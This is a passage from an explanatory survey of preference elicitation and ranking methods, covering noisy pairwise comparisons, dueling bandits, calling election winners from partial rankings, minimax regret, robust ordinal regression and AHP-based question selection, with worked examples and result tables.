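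The algorithm concentrates on the pairs that could change the answer. For the top 5 of 100 options, only 5 × 95 = 475 of the 4,950 pairs have one option inside the group and one outside. The algorithm fits utilities to the answers so far, looks for the pair among these 475 whose order is most in doubt, and shifts towards comparisons that would settle that order. It stops when reversing any of the 475 pairs would make the model fit the answers much worse.

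The theorem also covers only the order of the items. Estimating their utilities, or the probability that one item beats another when nobody has compared the two, still requires a model of the voters.

### Near-certain answers and broken models

The floor on win probabilities is essential to the theorem. For Bradley–Terry, c is 0.16 when the floor is 3/8 and 0.07 when it is 1/4. The same formula gives 0.0009 when the floor is 1/20. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a model could save many comparisons when some answers are nearly certain.

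In the extreme case where the better option always wins, ranking becomes ordinary sorting, which takes about n log n comparisons. Active ranking needs about n² log n just to find the best option, because it picks opponents at random. With 100 options, two neighbours in the order have identical results against the other 98 and differ only when they meet each other, so their scores are 1/99 apart. For the best option, the sum of 1/gap² is about 26,000, while a simple knockout would find that option in 99 comparisons.

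Heckel and colleagues used simulations to compare active ranking with PLPAC, which is based on sorting, and Beat the Mean. The guarantees of the latter two algorithms depend on the Bradley–Terry model or on properties it implies. The researchers used each algorithm to look for the best of ten options from simulated Bradley–Terry answers, and varied the largest win probability from 0.65 to 0.99. Active ranking needed the fewest comparisons over much of this range, but the other two needed fewer when the largest probability was very close to 1.

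The researchers then deliberately violated the model's assumptions. They gave ten options Bradley–Terry strengths of 10, 9, 8, ..., 1 and replaced a growing share of the win probabilities with random numbers between 0 and 1. Active ranking kept finding the right option. The other two algorithms needed many more comparisons and, more seriously, often gave the wrong answer, even when only a small share of the probabilities was random.

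This harsh test favoured active ranking. The right answer was the option with the highest score, which is what active ranking looks for, and the other algorithms were never meant for such data. Real voters are unlikely to depart from a model by picking probabilities at random. How far they depart from it varies. Heckel and colleagues cite evidence that such models fit poorly in many applications, while Bradley found no reason to doubt the formula in his taste test.

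### When a consistent order is enough

Some assumptions help much more than the Bradley–Terry assumption does. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking from Noisy Comparisons*, assume only that the options have a true order and that the better of any two wins more than half the time.

Suppose the better of any two options wins exactly 60 percent of the time. (Bradley–Terry doesn't allow this, because if A beats B and B beats C 60 percent of the time each, A must beat C 69 percent of the time.) With 100 options, the scores of neighbours in the ranking are then only 0.002 apart, although a direct comparison between them is 0.1 away from even odds. For a full ranking, the sum of 1/gap² is about 24.5 million using scores and 100/0.1² = 10,000 using direct comparisons. As the number of options n grows, active ranking needs about n³ log n comparisons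 and the direct method about n log n.

The direct method of Ren and colleagues builds a sorted list by inserting one option at a time. It compares the new option with the middle of the list, moves to the upper or lower half, and repeats. Because any answer may be wrong, it asks several times at each step and backtracks when later answers contradict an earlier choice. How close the comparisons will be isn't known in advance, so the method first assumes a large margin, then tries a smaller one if the option's position is still unclear. In simulations with margins of around 0.1, it needed far fewer comparisons than active ranking and the other algorithms tested.

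Bradley–Terry also implies a consistent order, but the floor on win probabilities cancels the benefit. If all the probabilities among 100 options lie between 1/4 and 3/4, the utilities can span at most ln 3, or about 1.1. Neighbouring options are then 0.011 apart on average. At that gap the better one wins only 50.3 percent of the time, so any method needs many votes to order the pair.

Ren and colleagues also found that the number of votes needed has the same order of magnitude under their weaker assumption as when the votes are known to follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Asking voters for their favourite among larger sets does not lower that order of magnitude in the worst case.

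The insertion method depends on a consistent order. If the majority preferences form a cycle, an option has no correct place in the ranking. Even when both methods produce a ranking, the results can differ. In the earlier example with A, B and C, insertion would put A first because it beats both of the others, while the scores put B first. One has to decide which ranking is wanted before comparing the effort each method requires.

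*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses a sorting algorithm to choose which models to compare. It divides the permitted error unevenly among the comparisons, giving a larger share to pairs that need more votes to decide. Accepting a nearly correct ranking can also reduce the number of votes needed. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) describes an active algorithm for this case and shows that careful random guessing can sometimes reduce the number much further.

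### Finding only the winner

Computer scientists call the search for a best option "dueling bandits." In the original bandit problem, a gambler plays several slot machines, or "bandits," to learn which one pays best. In the dueling version, the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) covers active ranking as one of the field's methods.

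Much of this research looks for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other more than half the time. In the example with A, B and C, that is A. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, assume only that such an option exists. The learner can then eliminate an option by finding any opponent that beats it. Suppose the winner beats B only 51 percent of the time, but C beats B 90 percent of the time. Showing that B loses to the winner takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 comparisons, while showing that it loses to C takes on the order of 1/0.4², or about 6. But the learner doesn't know in advance to try C, and finding it also takes comparisons. Saad and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable and give an algorithm that handles it about as well as possible. Under Bradley–Terry, the learner doesn't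 need to search for a stronger opponent, because the winner is always the strongest.

Sometimes the comparisons themselves matter, as when a website learns from the pages it shows its users. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) covers both this setting and the search for a winner. Here, regret is a penalty that builds up as the learner makes comparisons. Under weak regret, a comparison adds no penalty if the winner is one of the two options. Under strong regret, it adds no penalty only if the winner is compared with itself, which gives the learner no new information.

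### Win rates and average utility

Active ranking works even when voters disagree, because it doesn't model why an option wins. But a win rate depends more on how many people prefer an option than on how strongly they prefer it. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) instead studies rankings by average utility. It assumes that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, and that a unit of utility means the same for everyone.

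Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer A by 2 units and 40 percent prefer B by 5. The first group picks A 88 percent of the time and the second less than 1 percent of the time, so A wins 53 percent of all comparisons. Yet B's average utility is higher, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8 units. If each person votes once, adding more voters can't reveal this, because the votes would look the same if everyone slightly preferred A and picked it 53 percent of the time.

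Asking the same person about the same pair several times can distinguish the two cases, because strong preferences produce consistent answers. Aiyer and Shao show that the number of repetitions needed grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two options. The obvious method of estimating each person's utilities within their permitted range and averaging them can need on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions. When someone's true preference is as strong as the range allows, the estimate can be too low but never too high, and averaging over more people doesn't remove this bias. One of their better methods varies the number of repetitions at random, so the average per person stays constant however small Δ is.

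Public votes rarely include such repetitions. The January 2024 data from LM Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers, contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user. These votes are enough to rank models by how often they win, but few users can have judged the same two models on the same task more than once.

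## Finding an election winner from partly revealed rankings

Even if voters never make mistakes, a full ranking can be too much to ask of them. Online platforms such as Polis, where participants vote on each other's statements, can collect thousands of options. A group that needs only a winner can often stop asking questions early, because much of each ranking cannot change the result. Shah and Yu (2026), in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, study how early it can stop. They use next-best queries, which reveal each voter's ranking from the top down, one option at a time.

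### A winner after four answers

Under the Borda rule with four options, each voter gives 3 points to their favourite, then 2, 1 and 0 to the others. Suppose three voters rank the options a, b, c and d, and we know only that their top choices are a, a and b. An option gets its lowest possible score if it comes last on every ballot where it has not yet appeared, and its highest if it takes the next free place on those ballots.

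| Option | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---:|---:|
| a | 6 | 8 |
| b | 3 | 7 |
| c | 0 | 6 |
| d | 0 | 6 |

At this stage b can still win. It would have 7 points if the first two voters both put it second, and a would have only 6 if the third voter put it last. The third voter then names a as the next best. This gives a 8 points, while b can get no more than 7, and c and d no more than 5, so a wins after four queries. Complete rankings would have taken nine queries, three for each voter, since a voter's last place follows from the other three.

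In 2005, Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang introduced the terms "possible winner", for an option that wins under at least one way of completing the rankings, and "necessary winner", for one that wins under all of them. After three answers, all four options are possible winners, although c and d could at best tie with a. After the fourth answer, option a is a necessary winner.

Comparing bounds is a quick way to rule out some options, since an option cannot win if its upper bound is below another's lower bound. An option that is not ruled out may still be unable to win, because the completions that help it may help a rival more. For arbitrary partial rankings, deciding exactly which options can still win under Borda is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

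### Comparing with hindsight

Some elections are so close that nearly every answer matters, so no method can save many queries. Shah and Yu therefore compare an algorithm with someone who already knows every ranking and only has to prove the result. They divide the number of queries the algorithm makes by the smallest number needed to prove who won. The competitive ratio is the highest value of this fraction across all elections.

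In the example, no set of three answers would have proved that a wins, so the minimum is four queries. An algorithm that collects everyone's first choice and then everyone's second choice before checking the scores would make six queries, a ratio of 1.5.

For plurality, where the option with the most first places wins, the best possible ratio is 2. If 100 voters split 51 to 49, the answers of the 51 supporters prove the result. An algorithm doesn't know who the supporters are, so if it asks voters in an unlucky order, it needs all 100 answers, almost twice as many. The ratio never exceeds 2, because any proof has to include the answers of at least half the voters. If it included fewer, the remaining voters could all favour another option and make it win.

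Under k-approval, each voter gives one point to each of their top k options. For k of 2 or more, the best possible ratio is k, and asking everyone for their top k achieves it. In the worst case, nearly all voters rank the winner first, so one answer from each of them proves that the winner has their point. But the algorithm has to go k places down the ballots to find the few voters who left each rival out of their top k.

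### Borda elections

Going round by round can waste many queries under Borda. Suppose 101 voters rank 20 options. Fifty rank *a* first and *b* second, and another fifty rank *b* first and *a* second. The last voter ranks *a* 19th and *b* 20th, so *a* wins by one point. After two rounds, only *a* and *b* can still win, and the first hundred voters have already placed both. An algorithm that keeps asking everyone makes up to 1,919 queries. Shah and Yu's first algorithm, LevelPruning, stops asking voters who have placed every option still in contention. It makes 219 queries, two to each voter and 17 more to the last.

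With m options, the competitive ratio of LevelPruning grows no faster than m^(2/3) and at least as fast as √m. A second algorithm, MultiscaleScore, guarantees a ratio of order √m. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol derived the MultiscaleScore guarantee from an earlier version of the paper.

Such a guarantee is possible because of how Borda adds up points. Before anyone answers, every option could still be first on every ballot, and each answer lowers a rival's maximum by at most one point. So if the winner's average position is r, ruling out a rival takes at least r − 1 answers per voter on average, even in hindsight. When the winner's average position is poor, the shortest proof is therefore long, and an algorithm can ask many questions without a high ratio. Few other options can match a winner with a good average position.

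MultiscaleScore uses this by testing whether any option has an average position of 1 or better, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to about √m. To test position g, it collects every voter's top 2g options. At most 2g − 1 options can then still have an average position of g or better. For each of these, the algorithm queries only voters who have not yet revealed its position, until their answers give the option's exact score or show that its average position is worse than g. If no option passes any of the tests, the algorithm collects the complete rankings.

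The proven upper limit on the ratio for five or more options is 20√m. Asking for complete rankings already guarantees a ratio of at most m, so the new limit improves on that only with more than 400 options. Shah and Yu also prove that no algorithm for Borda can have a ratio below 3. It is not known whether any algorithm can keep the ratio below a fixed number for any number of options.

### Why majority contests need more questions

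A Condorcet-consistent rule always elects the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other, if there is one. Shah and Yu prove that for every such rule, the competitive ratio grows in proportion to the number of options.

Their proof uses an election with 100 voters and 20 options. Forty-nine voters rank w first and c second. Another 47 put w and c in the last two places, and only two of these prefer w. The remaining four rank c just above w in the middle of their ballots, with the other 18 options arranged so that w beats each of them by 51 to 49. w also beats c by 51 to 49, but only because of the two voters who rank w second to last and c last.

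An algorithm has to find those two ballots among the 47. It needs 19 queries on each ballot to learn which of w and c comes last, so if it checks the ballots in the worst order, it needs at least 46 × 19 = 874 queries. Someone who already knew the rankings could prove the result with 131, by asking the 49 supporters only for their first choice and going further down six other ballots. As the number of voters grows, the ratio of the algorithm's queries to those needed for the proof approaches 19.

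A Condorcet winner can thus be near the bottom of almost half the ballots, and a proof that it wins can omit most of those ballots. This is not possible under Borda, because an option gets fewer points from every ballot that ranks it low. In this election, w would lose under Borda.

The ratio grows more slowly than the number of options, m, for Borda and for k-approval with short lists, but not for every rule that awards points by position. Under veto, where each voter gives a point to every option except their last choice, the best possible ratio is m − 1. Half-approval, which gives points to the top half of each ranking, also has a ratio proportional to m.

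Such worst cases seem to be rare. Shah and Yu ran LevelPruning on real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, using at least 7,000 elections for each of seven rules. The median ratio was typically close to 2 and showed no clear upward trend as the number of options grew. Condorcet-consistent rules did about as well as most others, while Borda did slightly better and veto slightly worse. Dropping voters early helped Borda most and made no difference for k-approval.

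The voters in all of these datasets had completed a full ranking, so the tests provide little evidence about platforms with thousands of statements. A ratio near 2 also doesn't show how much work voters were spared, because if even the shortest proof requires half of every ranking, a ratio of 2 means asking voters for their full rankings.

### Choosing before the winner is certain

A group may accept an option that is nearly as good as the winner. Lu's thesis, *Group Decision Making with Partial Preferences* (2015), which builds on work with Craig Boutilier, measures how much a group could lose by choosing before the rankings are complete. For each option, Lu finds the way of completing the rankings that would put it furthest behind the winner. This shortfall is the option's maximum regret, and the option with the smallest maximum regret is the minimax-regret choice.

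In the Borda example, if we stop after the three top choices and elect a, the winner could score at most one point less than the best candidate, since b might have 7 points and a only 6. If we elect b, the gap could be five points, and if we elect c or d, it could be eight. So a is already the safest choice, and the fourth answer reduces its maximum regret to zero.

The safest choice may be an option that cannot win. Suppose voters each approve two options, and 10 approve a and b while 10 approve b and c. The other 21 approve a, c or both, but not b. Then b has 20 approvals and is certain to lose, because a or c must have at least 21. But b is at most 11 approvals behind the winner, while a or c could be 21 behind. Lu sees no problem in choosing b. In a public election, voters may well object to an option that could not have won. Lu suggests that those who insist on a possible winner can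 pick the possible winner with the lowest maximum regret.

Regret here is measured in the voting rule's points. Borda treats the gap between a voter's first and second choices as equal to the gap between their second and third, although nobody has measured whether the voter sees them that way. A guarantee of "at most one point" of regret therefore applies to the candidates' scores, not to how satisfied the voters will be.

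Lu's method also uses regret to decide whom to ask. It takes the safest option so far and the rival that could beat it by the most, and asks the question that could narrow this gap the most. After three answers in the example, the safest option is a and the rival is b. Asking either of the first two voters could narrow the gap by one point, if the answer is not b. Asking the third voter could narrow it by two, by moving a from last place to second, so the method asks the third voter, as in the example.

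Lu tested this with Borda scoring on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and on 3,662 complete ballots for 12 candidates in the 2002 Irish election in Dublin North. The table shows the number of queries per voter needed to identify a winner with certainty.

| Queries per voter | Sushi | Dublin North |
|---|---:|---:|
| Next-best, guided by regret | 3.40 | 5.47 |
| Next-best, round by round | 4.18 | 6.91 |
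| Next-best, random voter | 5.50 | 8.38 |
| Next-best, complete ranking | 9 | 11 |
| Pairwise, guided by regret | 11.82 | 18.57 |
| Pairwise, random | 20.63 | 31.22 |
| Pairwise, complete ranking by merge sort | 25 | 33 |

With next-best queries, the regret-guided method needed 38 percent of a complete ranking for sushi and 50 percent for Dublin North. With pairwise comparisons, it needed 47 and 56 percent of what merge sort, a standard sorting method, would take. (Compared with the 22 comparisons of the most efficient sort, the saving for sushi is a little smaller.)

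Accepting some regret reduces the number of questions much further. In Dublin North, fewer than six comparisons per voter cut the maximum regret to 18 percent of its starting value, while random questions needed 24 per voter to do the same. Lu drew every answer from a recorded ranking, so the simulated voters never contradicted themselves. Real voters sometimes would, and then even a "necessary" winner could be wrong.

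### Using a model to decide how much to ask

Asking one voter at a time is slow. Lu gives the example of three people scheduling a meeting by email, where each question can be sent only after someone has answered the previous one. Asking everyone at once for their top k options would be faster, but the organisers then have to choose k in advance, so they need some idea of how voters' rankings are likely to vary.

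One way to describe this is a Mallows model, which has a central ranking and a number φ between 0 and 1. The probability of any ranking is

P(ranking) = φᵈ/Z,

where d is the number of pairs it orders differently from the central ranking, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three options and φ = 0.5, the central ranking has a probability of 38 percent. Each ranking that swaps one pair of neighbours has 19 percent, and the reversed ranking has 5 percent. When φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely, and when φ is close to 0 nearly everyone agrees. The Plackett–Luce model has a strength for every option, whereas the main parameter here is itself an order.

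A population with several kinds of taste needs a mixture of Mallows models, in which each group has its own central ranking, its own φ and its own share of the population. Lu and Boutilier developed a method for learning such mixtures from any consistent set of pairwise comparisons. It repeatedly completes people's rankings with random draws that fit their answers and follow the current model, then re-estimates the groups. Lu used it to fit six groups to the sushi data. Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, point out that this method gives no measure of uncertainty. Their Bayesian method can estimate, for example, the probability that an option belongs in a group's top five, and allows other ways of measuring the distance between rankings.

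To choose k, Lu generates many elections with complete rankings from a model or past data. For each election, Lu keeps only the top k options on every ballot and calculates the minimax regret. Lu then chooses the smallest k that keeps regret below a chosen limit in a large enough share of the elections. With ten options, 100 sample elections are enough to estimate this share to within 17 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, but estimating it to within one point takes 28,842 elections.

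In simulations with ten options, 100 voters and φ = 0.6, asking for each voter's top four kept the regret at or below 0.6 points per voter in 90 of 100 elections. When all rankings were equally likely, voters had to list five to seven options for a reasonable guarantee. On the sushi data, split into elections of 100 voters, the top five were usually enough to find a necessary winner. Actual losses were much smaller than the guarantees. With φ = 0.6, the minimax-regret choice was nearly always the true winner even when voters named only their favourite. These tests used single Mallows models and real data. Lu also proposed learned mixtures as a source of sample elections but did not test them for this purpose.

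The organisers use the parameters only to plan the questions. If the model is wrong, they may ask for lists that are too long or too short. But they calculate the final regret from the voters' answers alone, so errors in the model cannot make a risky choice look safe.

### Electing a committee

Choosing several winners changes which questions are useful. In *Query-Based Committee Selection*, Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon (2026) simulated elections in which 100 voters elect the 50 candidates, out of 100, with the most Borda points. They compared next-best queries with queries that ask a voter to split a set of candidates into a better and a worse half. For the same voter effort, splitting almost always produced a committee closer to the correct one.

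This result depends on how one measures effort. Under one of the two formulas used in the simulations, picking a favourite from 100 candidates takes 152 units of effort and splitting them in half takes 200, but the favourite gives at most 6.6 bits of information and the split up to 96. The other formula assigns both tasks the same effort. The paper also discusses a third formula, not used in the simulations, that counts only the candidates a voter has to pick out. The two tasks would then take 1 and 50 units, and naming a favourite would give more information per unit of effort. Asking voters to split the candidates in half also suits an election that chooses exactly half of them, so the advantage may be smaller for a committee of three.

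A committee may also have to represent minorities. Springham, Elkind and colleagues (2026), in *Multiwinner Voting with Spatial Preferences under Incomplete Information*, use a fairness condition called EJR+. Suppose 10,000 voters elect a committee of ten, and 2,000 of them all approve of the same unelected candidate. These voters are a fifth of the electorate, so EJR+ requires that at least one of them approve of at least a fifth of the committee, or two members. The required number of members is proportional to the size of the group.

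Springham and colleagues assume that candidates have known positions on a few issues, and that each voter approves of everyone within a certain range on every issue. Voters can reveal their limits by answering questions such as whether they would reject every candidate more economically focused than a given one. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining positions for a limit. The algorithm first selects a tentative committee using an estimate of how voters' ranges are distributed, then checks it using every voter's answers about a small set of candidates. If the check fails, it collects all the voters' approvals. With enough voters, the average number of questions per voter depends on the number of issues and seats, but not on the number of candidates.

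As in Lu's method, a bad estimate leads to extra questions but doesn't make the result unfair. The assumption that each voter likes a single range of projects matters more, because the fairness guarantee doesn't cover an electorate in which some voters like very cheap and very ambitious projects but nothing in between.

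## Advising one decision maker without fixing the weights

A person choosing a flat alone has to trade size against quiet and distance. People find it hard to state the weights behind these trade-offs, so analysts usually infer them from choices between whole options. A few choices are nearly always consistent with a wide range of weights. Some algorithms generate further questions until the weights are known almost exactly, but an adviser can often give good advice much sooner.

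### Conclusions that hold for every possible weight

Robust ordinal regression keeps every set of weights that fits the person's answers. It treats one option as better than another only if the first scores higher under every one of those sets.

Suppose each flat has a score for size and a score for quiet, with weight w on size and 1 − w on quiet. A tenant prefers a flat with scores (8, 3) to one with (4, 6). This means that

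8w + 3(1 − w) > 4w + 6(1 − w), so w > 3/7.

For this tenant, a flat with scores (7, 4) must be better than one with (5, 5), because all the remaining weights satisfy w > 1/3. But (6, 2) is better than (3, 5) only if w > 1/2, and the remaining weights lie on both sides of 1/2. The method leaves this pair undecided, so its output is a partial order. Further answers can settle more pairs, and they never reverse a conclusion as long as they are consistent with the earlier answers.

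An analyst could instead pick one weight from the range, such as the midpoint, 5/7. That would rank (6, 2) above (3, 5), but only because of the analyst's choice. Corrente, Greco and colleagues note in *Robust Ordinal Regression* that such a choice could be considered "arbitrary and meaningless". In *Necessary and possible preference structures*, Giarlotta and Greco (2013) call a preference necessary if every ranking in a set agrees on it and possible if at least one does, much like the necessary and possible winners of an election.

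With many criteria, a computer can use linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to quickly find the consistent weights least favourable to one option relative to another. If the option is still ahead under those weights, it is ahead under all consistent weights. In the example, the worst case for (7, 4) against (5, 5) is w = 3/7, where (7, 4) still leads by 2/7 of a point.

A weighted sum can't describe someone who likes olives and likes pineapple but dislikes them together. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2022) therefore allows a separate value for any combination of features. In one of its examples, four features are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, but having the first three together subtracts 10. But eight features form 255 combinations, and if each had its own value, a person's answers would settle only the new pairs that follow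 by transitivity.

The program therefore uses only the simplest models that fit the answers, which are those with the smallest interacting combinations and, among these, the fewest values. In the later version, *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023), the program predicts a preference only if all the simplest models agree. Suppose we know only that someone prefers a pizza with olives to one with anchovies. One simple model gives olives a positive value, and another gives anchovies a negative value. The models disagree on whether a pizza with both is better than a plain one, so the program makes no prediction. Its predictions don't depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers, but they do depend on the assumption that simple models are more likely to be right.

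### What abstaining gains

In the 2022 tests, simulated people sorted up to 25 options with five yes-or-no features into tiers. The cautious method predicted fewer preferences than either a linear program that picked one set of values or a support vector machine, a standard classification method. But a larger share of its predictions were correct, and this advantage was clear after about 15 options. Whenever it had to add another combination of features to fit the answers, it made fewer predictions for a while.

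The 2023 paper also tested the method on film ratings by 50 people, with each film described by eight genres.

| Method | Pairs predicted | Predictions that were correct | Untied pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robust ordinal regression | 60% | 76% | 83% |
| Linear regression | 100% | 55% | 90% |
| SVM | 100% | 55% | 92% |
| Nearest neighbours | 82% | 48% | 65% |

The test counts every prediction about two films with the same rating as an error, and the robust method scored higher than linear regression, 76 percent to 55, mainly because it made fewer of these predictions. Linear regression made a prediction for every pair and got 90 percent of the untied pairs right, so about four in ten pairs must have been ties, and these account for most of its errors. Whether making fewer predictions about ties is an advantage depends on what a tie means, since someone who gives two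 films 7 out of 10 may still prefer one of them.

### Choosing the option with the least regret

A partial order may not identify a single best option. Minimax regret, which Lu applied to incomplete ballots, can also help one person choose when the weights are uncertain. It picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most another option could outscore it by under any weights that fit the person's answers.

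In *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, Adam and Destercke illustrate this with four sandwiches. A high price score means the sandwich is cheap.

| Sandwich | Flavour | Price | Maximum regret | Strongest rival |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Cheese | 5 | 9 | 5 | Duck |
| Duck | 10 | 0 | 9 | Cheese |
| Fish | 8 | 4 | 5 | Cheese |
| Ham | 7 | 7 | 3 | Duck |

Before the customer answers any questions, ham is the safest choice. At worst, the customer cares only about flavour, and duck would have been 3 points better. As in Lu's method, the next question compares the safest option, ham, with its strongest rival, duck.

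Suppose the customer's true weight on flavour is 0.9. Duck is then worth 9 points and ham 7, so the customer picks duck. This choice implies a weight above 0.7, and duck is the best of the four at every such weight. One answer has therefore reduced the maximum regret to zero, although the weight could still be anywhere between 0.7 and 1. If the customer had picked ham, a second question, ham or cheese, would have identified the best option. Fish is never the best, because it beats ham only at weights above 3/4 and duck only at weights below 2/3.

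In larger problems, the questions continue until the maximum regret of the safest option falls below a chosen tolerance. A tolerance of zero guarantees the best option (*RIGA*, 2023). Wang and Boutilier used this approach in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* because utility functions are often too large and complex to elicit in full. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues found in *Constraint-Based Optimization and Utility Elicitation Using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (2006) that several ways of choosing questions reduced regret with few queries and were fast enough for live use.

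The guarantee applies only to the options on the list. If the shop adds a chicken sandwich with scores (9, 3), the chicken beats duck for any weight below 0.75. The customer's answer no longer settles the choice, and duck's maximum regret rises from zero to 0.2. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes more generally that a small regret bound doesn't show that the weights are accurate, and usually doesn't carry over to another set of options. An accurate estimate of the weights can be reused when the options change.

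### When an answer is wrong

Suppose the same customer, with a true weight of 0.9, absent-mindedly picks ham over duck. The method rules out every weight above 0.7, including the true one. The next question is about ham and cheese, and the customer correctly picks ham. Ham is the best sandwich for every remaining weight, between 0.5 and 0.7, so the method recommends it with a maximum regret of zero, although the true loss is 2 points. The two answers don't contradict each other, so there is no sign of the mistake.

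Robust ordinal regression has the same weakness, since it also treats every answer as certain. A flexible model may even fit a mistaken answer by adding an interaction that doesn't exist.

*Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such mistakes matter. Simulated users chose among 1,000 options and gave the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. The table shows the average number of queries and, in brackets, how often each method found the best option in 100 runs.

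| Criteria | Minimax regret | Bayesian | Counting mistakes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 4.6 (60%) | 12.1 (97%) | 10.7 (100%) |
| 4 | 7.8 (34%) | 17.9 (99%) | 22.2 (100%) |
| 5 | 11.9 (34%) | 26.5 (97%) | 30.4 (97%) |
| 6 | 16.7 (28%) | 35.9 (100%) | 35.9 (100%) |

With three criteria, minimax regret was right about as often as it would be if any wrong answer ruined the result. If each answer has a 90 percent chance of being correct, the chance of 4.6 correct answers in a row is 0.9^4.6, or 62 percent. The other two methods were far more reliable but needed about two to three times as many queries. These figures don't measure how much worse the wrong choices were than the best option, and among 1,000 options the second best may be almost as good.

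The Bayesian method starts with a probability for each possible set of weights and updates these probabilities after each answer. If all weights on flavour are equally likely initially, the customer's weight has a 30 percent chance of being above 0.7. With a 10 percent error rate, the mistaken choice of ham over duck lowers this to 4.5 percent rather than zero, so later answers can still correct the mistake. The method recommends the option with the highest expected utility and stops when the expected loss is small. But the calculation was slow, taking 2.6 to 5.5 seconds per query, and the method requires initial probabilities for the weights.

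Escamocher and colleagues' method does not use these probabilities. It draws 4,000 sets of weights at random and counts how many of the user's answers each set contradicts. It keeps the sets that contradict at most two more answers than the best set does. The next question compares two options that are each best under many of the remaining sets, and the questions end when the same option is best under all the remaining sets. Each step took about 0.04 seconds. A slower variant, which searched for the question that would split the sets most evenly, needed only 28 questions with six criteria.

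In a test with four criteria, the faster version was still right 88 percent of the time when a quarter of the simulated users' answers were wrong. These users were as likely to make a mistake on an easy question as on a hard one. Real people probably make more of their mistakes when choosing between options they value almost equally, where a wrong answer does less harm.

Another approach allows for a limited number of wrong answers. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes how Bertsimas and O'Hair gave each answer a "flip" variable that lets the program treat the answer as wrong. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) adapts the idea by capping the share of wrong answers. With 20 answers and a cap of 10 percent, the program may disregard any two. More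 weights remain possible as a result, so a guarantee based on them will usually take more questions.

Adam and Destercke attach a degree of confidence to each answer. If the confidence is 0.7, weights that contradict the answer keep a possibility of 0.3 instead of dropping to zero. When no weights are fully compatible with all the answers, the method reports a conflict. The cause may be a careless answer or the wrong kind of model. For example, someone who judges each sandwich mainly by its worse score does not follow a weighted sum of flavour and price.

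### Asking how many times better

In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, people say which of two options they prefer and by how much. These ratio judgements usually range from 1, for equal preference, to 9. The method turns them into priorities, positive numbers that add up to 1. AHP therefore assumes that "three times as good" is meaningful, which ordinary pairwise comparisons can't establish.

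The judgements rarely fit together exactly. Suppose someone judges A twice as good as B, B twice as good as C, but A only three times as good as C, instead of four. One common solution is a least-squares fit on logarithms. It chooses a number x for each option to minimise

the sum, over the pairs judged, of (log a(i, j) − (x(i) − x(j)))²,

where a(i, j) is the judged ratio. The priorities are proportional to the exponentials of the x's. Here the fit spreads the discrepancy evenly, making A about 1.8 times as good as B, B 1.8 times as good as C, and A 3.3 times as good as C.

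The fit doesn't need a judgement on every pair, provided that the judged pairs connect all the options. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, propose ALEC, a method for choosing questions when the aim is only to find the best option. It starts with enough judgements to connect the options. After every answer, it refits the priorities and updates the ranking. The person then compares the leader with the highest-ranked option they haven't yet compared it with. Once they have compared the leader with every other option, ALEC moves on to the second-placed option. If an answer changes the leader, the next questions are about the new one.

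Calvo Pascual and Mazurek illustrate this with Saaty's judgements about the consumption of seven drinks. Six initial judgements give priorities in the proportions 12 for water, 6 each for coffee and soda, 3 each for tea, beer and milk, and 1 for wine. The person has already compared water with coffee and soda, so ALEC asks about water and tea, then water and beer. Both answers favour water 3 to 1. The upper bound on the probability that another drink actually ranks first falls from 35 percent to 14 percent after the first answer and to 5 percent after the second. With a limit of 10 percent, the questions end after 8 of the 21 possible judgements.

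These direct questions are useful because errors accumulate along a chain of comparisons. At the start, water and beer are linked only through coffee and tea. If every judgement has an independent error of the same size, the estimated gap between water and beer has three times the variance of a single judgement. Comparing the two directly reduces this to three quarters of a single judgement's variance, and no other single question reduces it as much. This result doesn't show which gap is most worth measuring, so ALEC's focus on the leader is a rule of thumb.

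### When to stop

When two options are nearly equal, either is a good choice, so ALEC's recommended stopping rule allows a small loss, such as 5 percent. For each option other than the leading one, ALEC calculates the probability that the leading option's priority is more than 5 percent below that option's. It stops when these probabilities add up to at most 10 percent, or when the number of additional questions reaches twice the number of options.

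Stopping once the leader has beaten every rival directly can miss the option with the highest priority, because the least-squares fit takes the size of each win into account. For example, if A is 1.1 times as good as B and as C, but B is 5 times as good as C, then B gets the highest priority. In the main simulations, an option that won all its comparisons was also the winner of the full set of judgements in 83 to 96 percent of runs.

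The next table shows how often each method of choosing questions found the truly best of 15 options after 30 of the 105 possible judgements, in 1,000 simulated runs. At the three noise levels, a typical judgement was off by a factor of about 1.2, 1.35 or 1.65.

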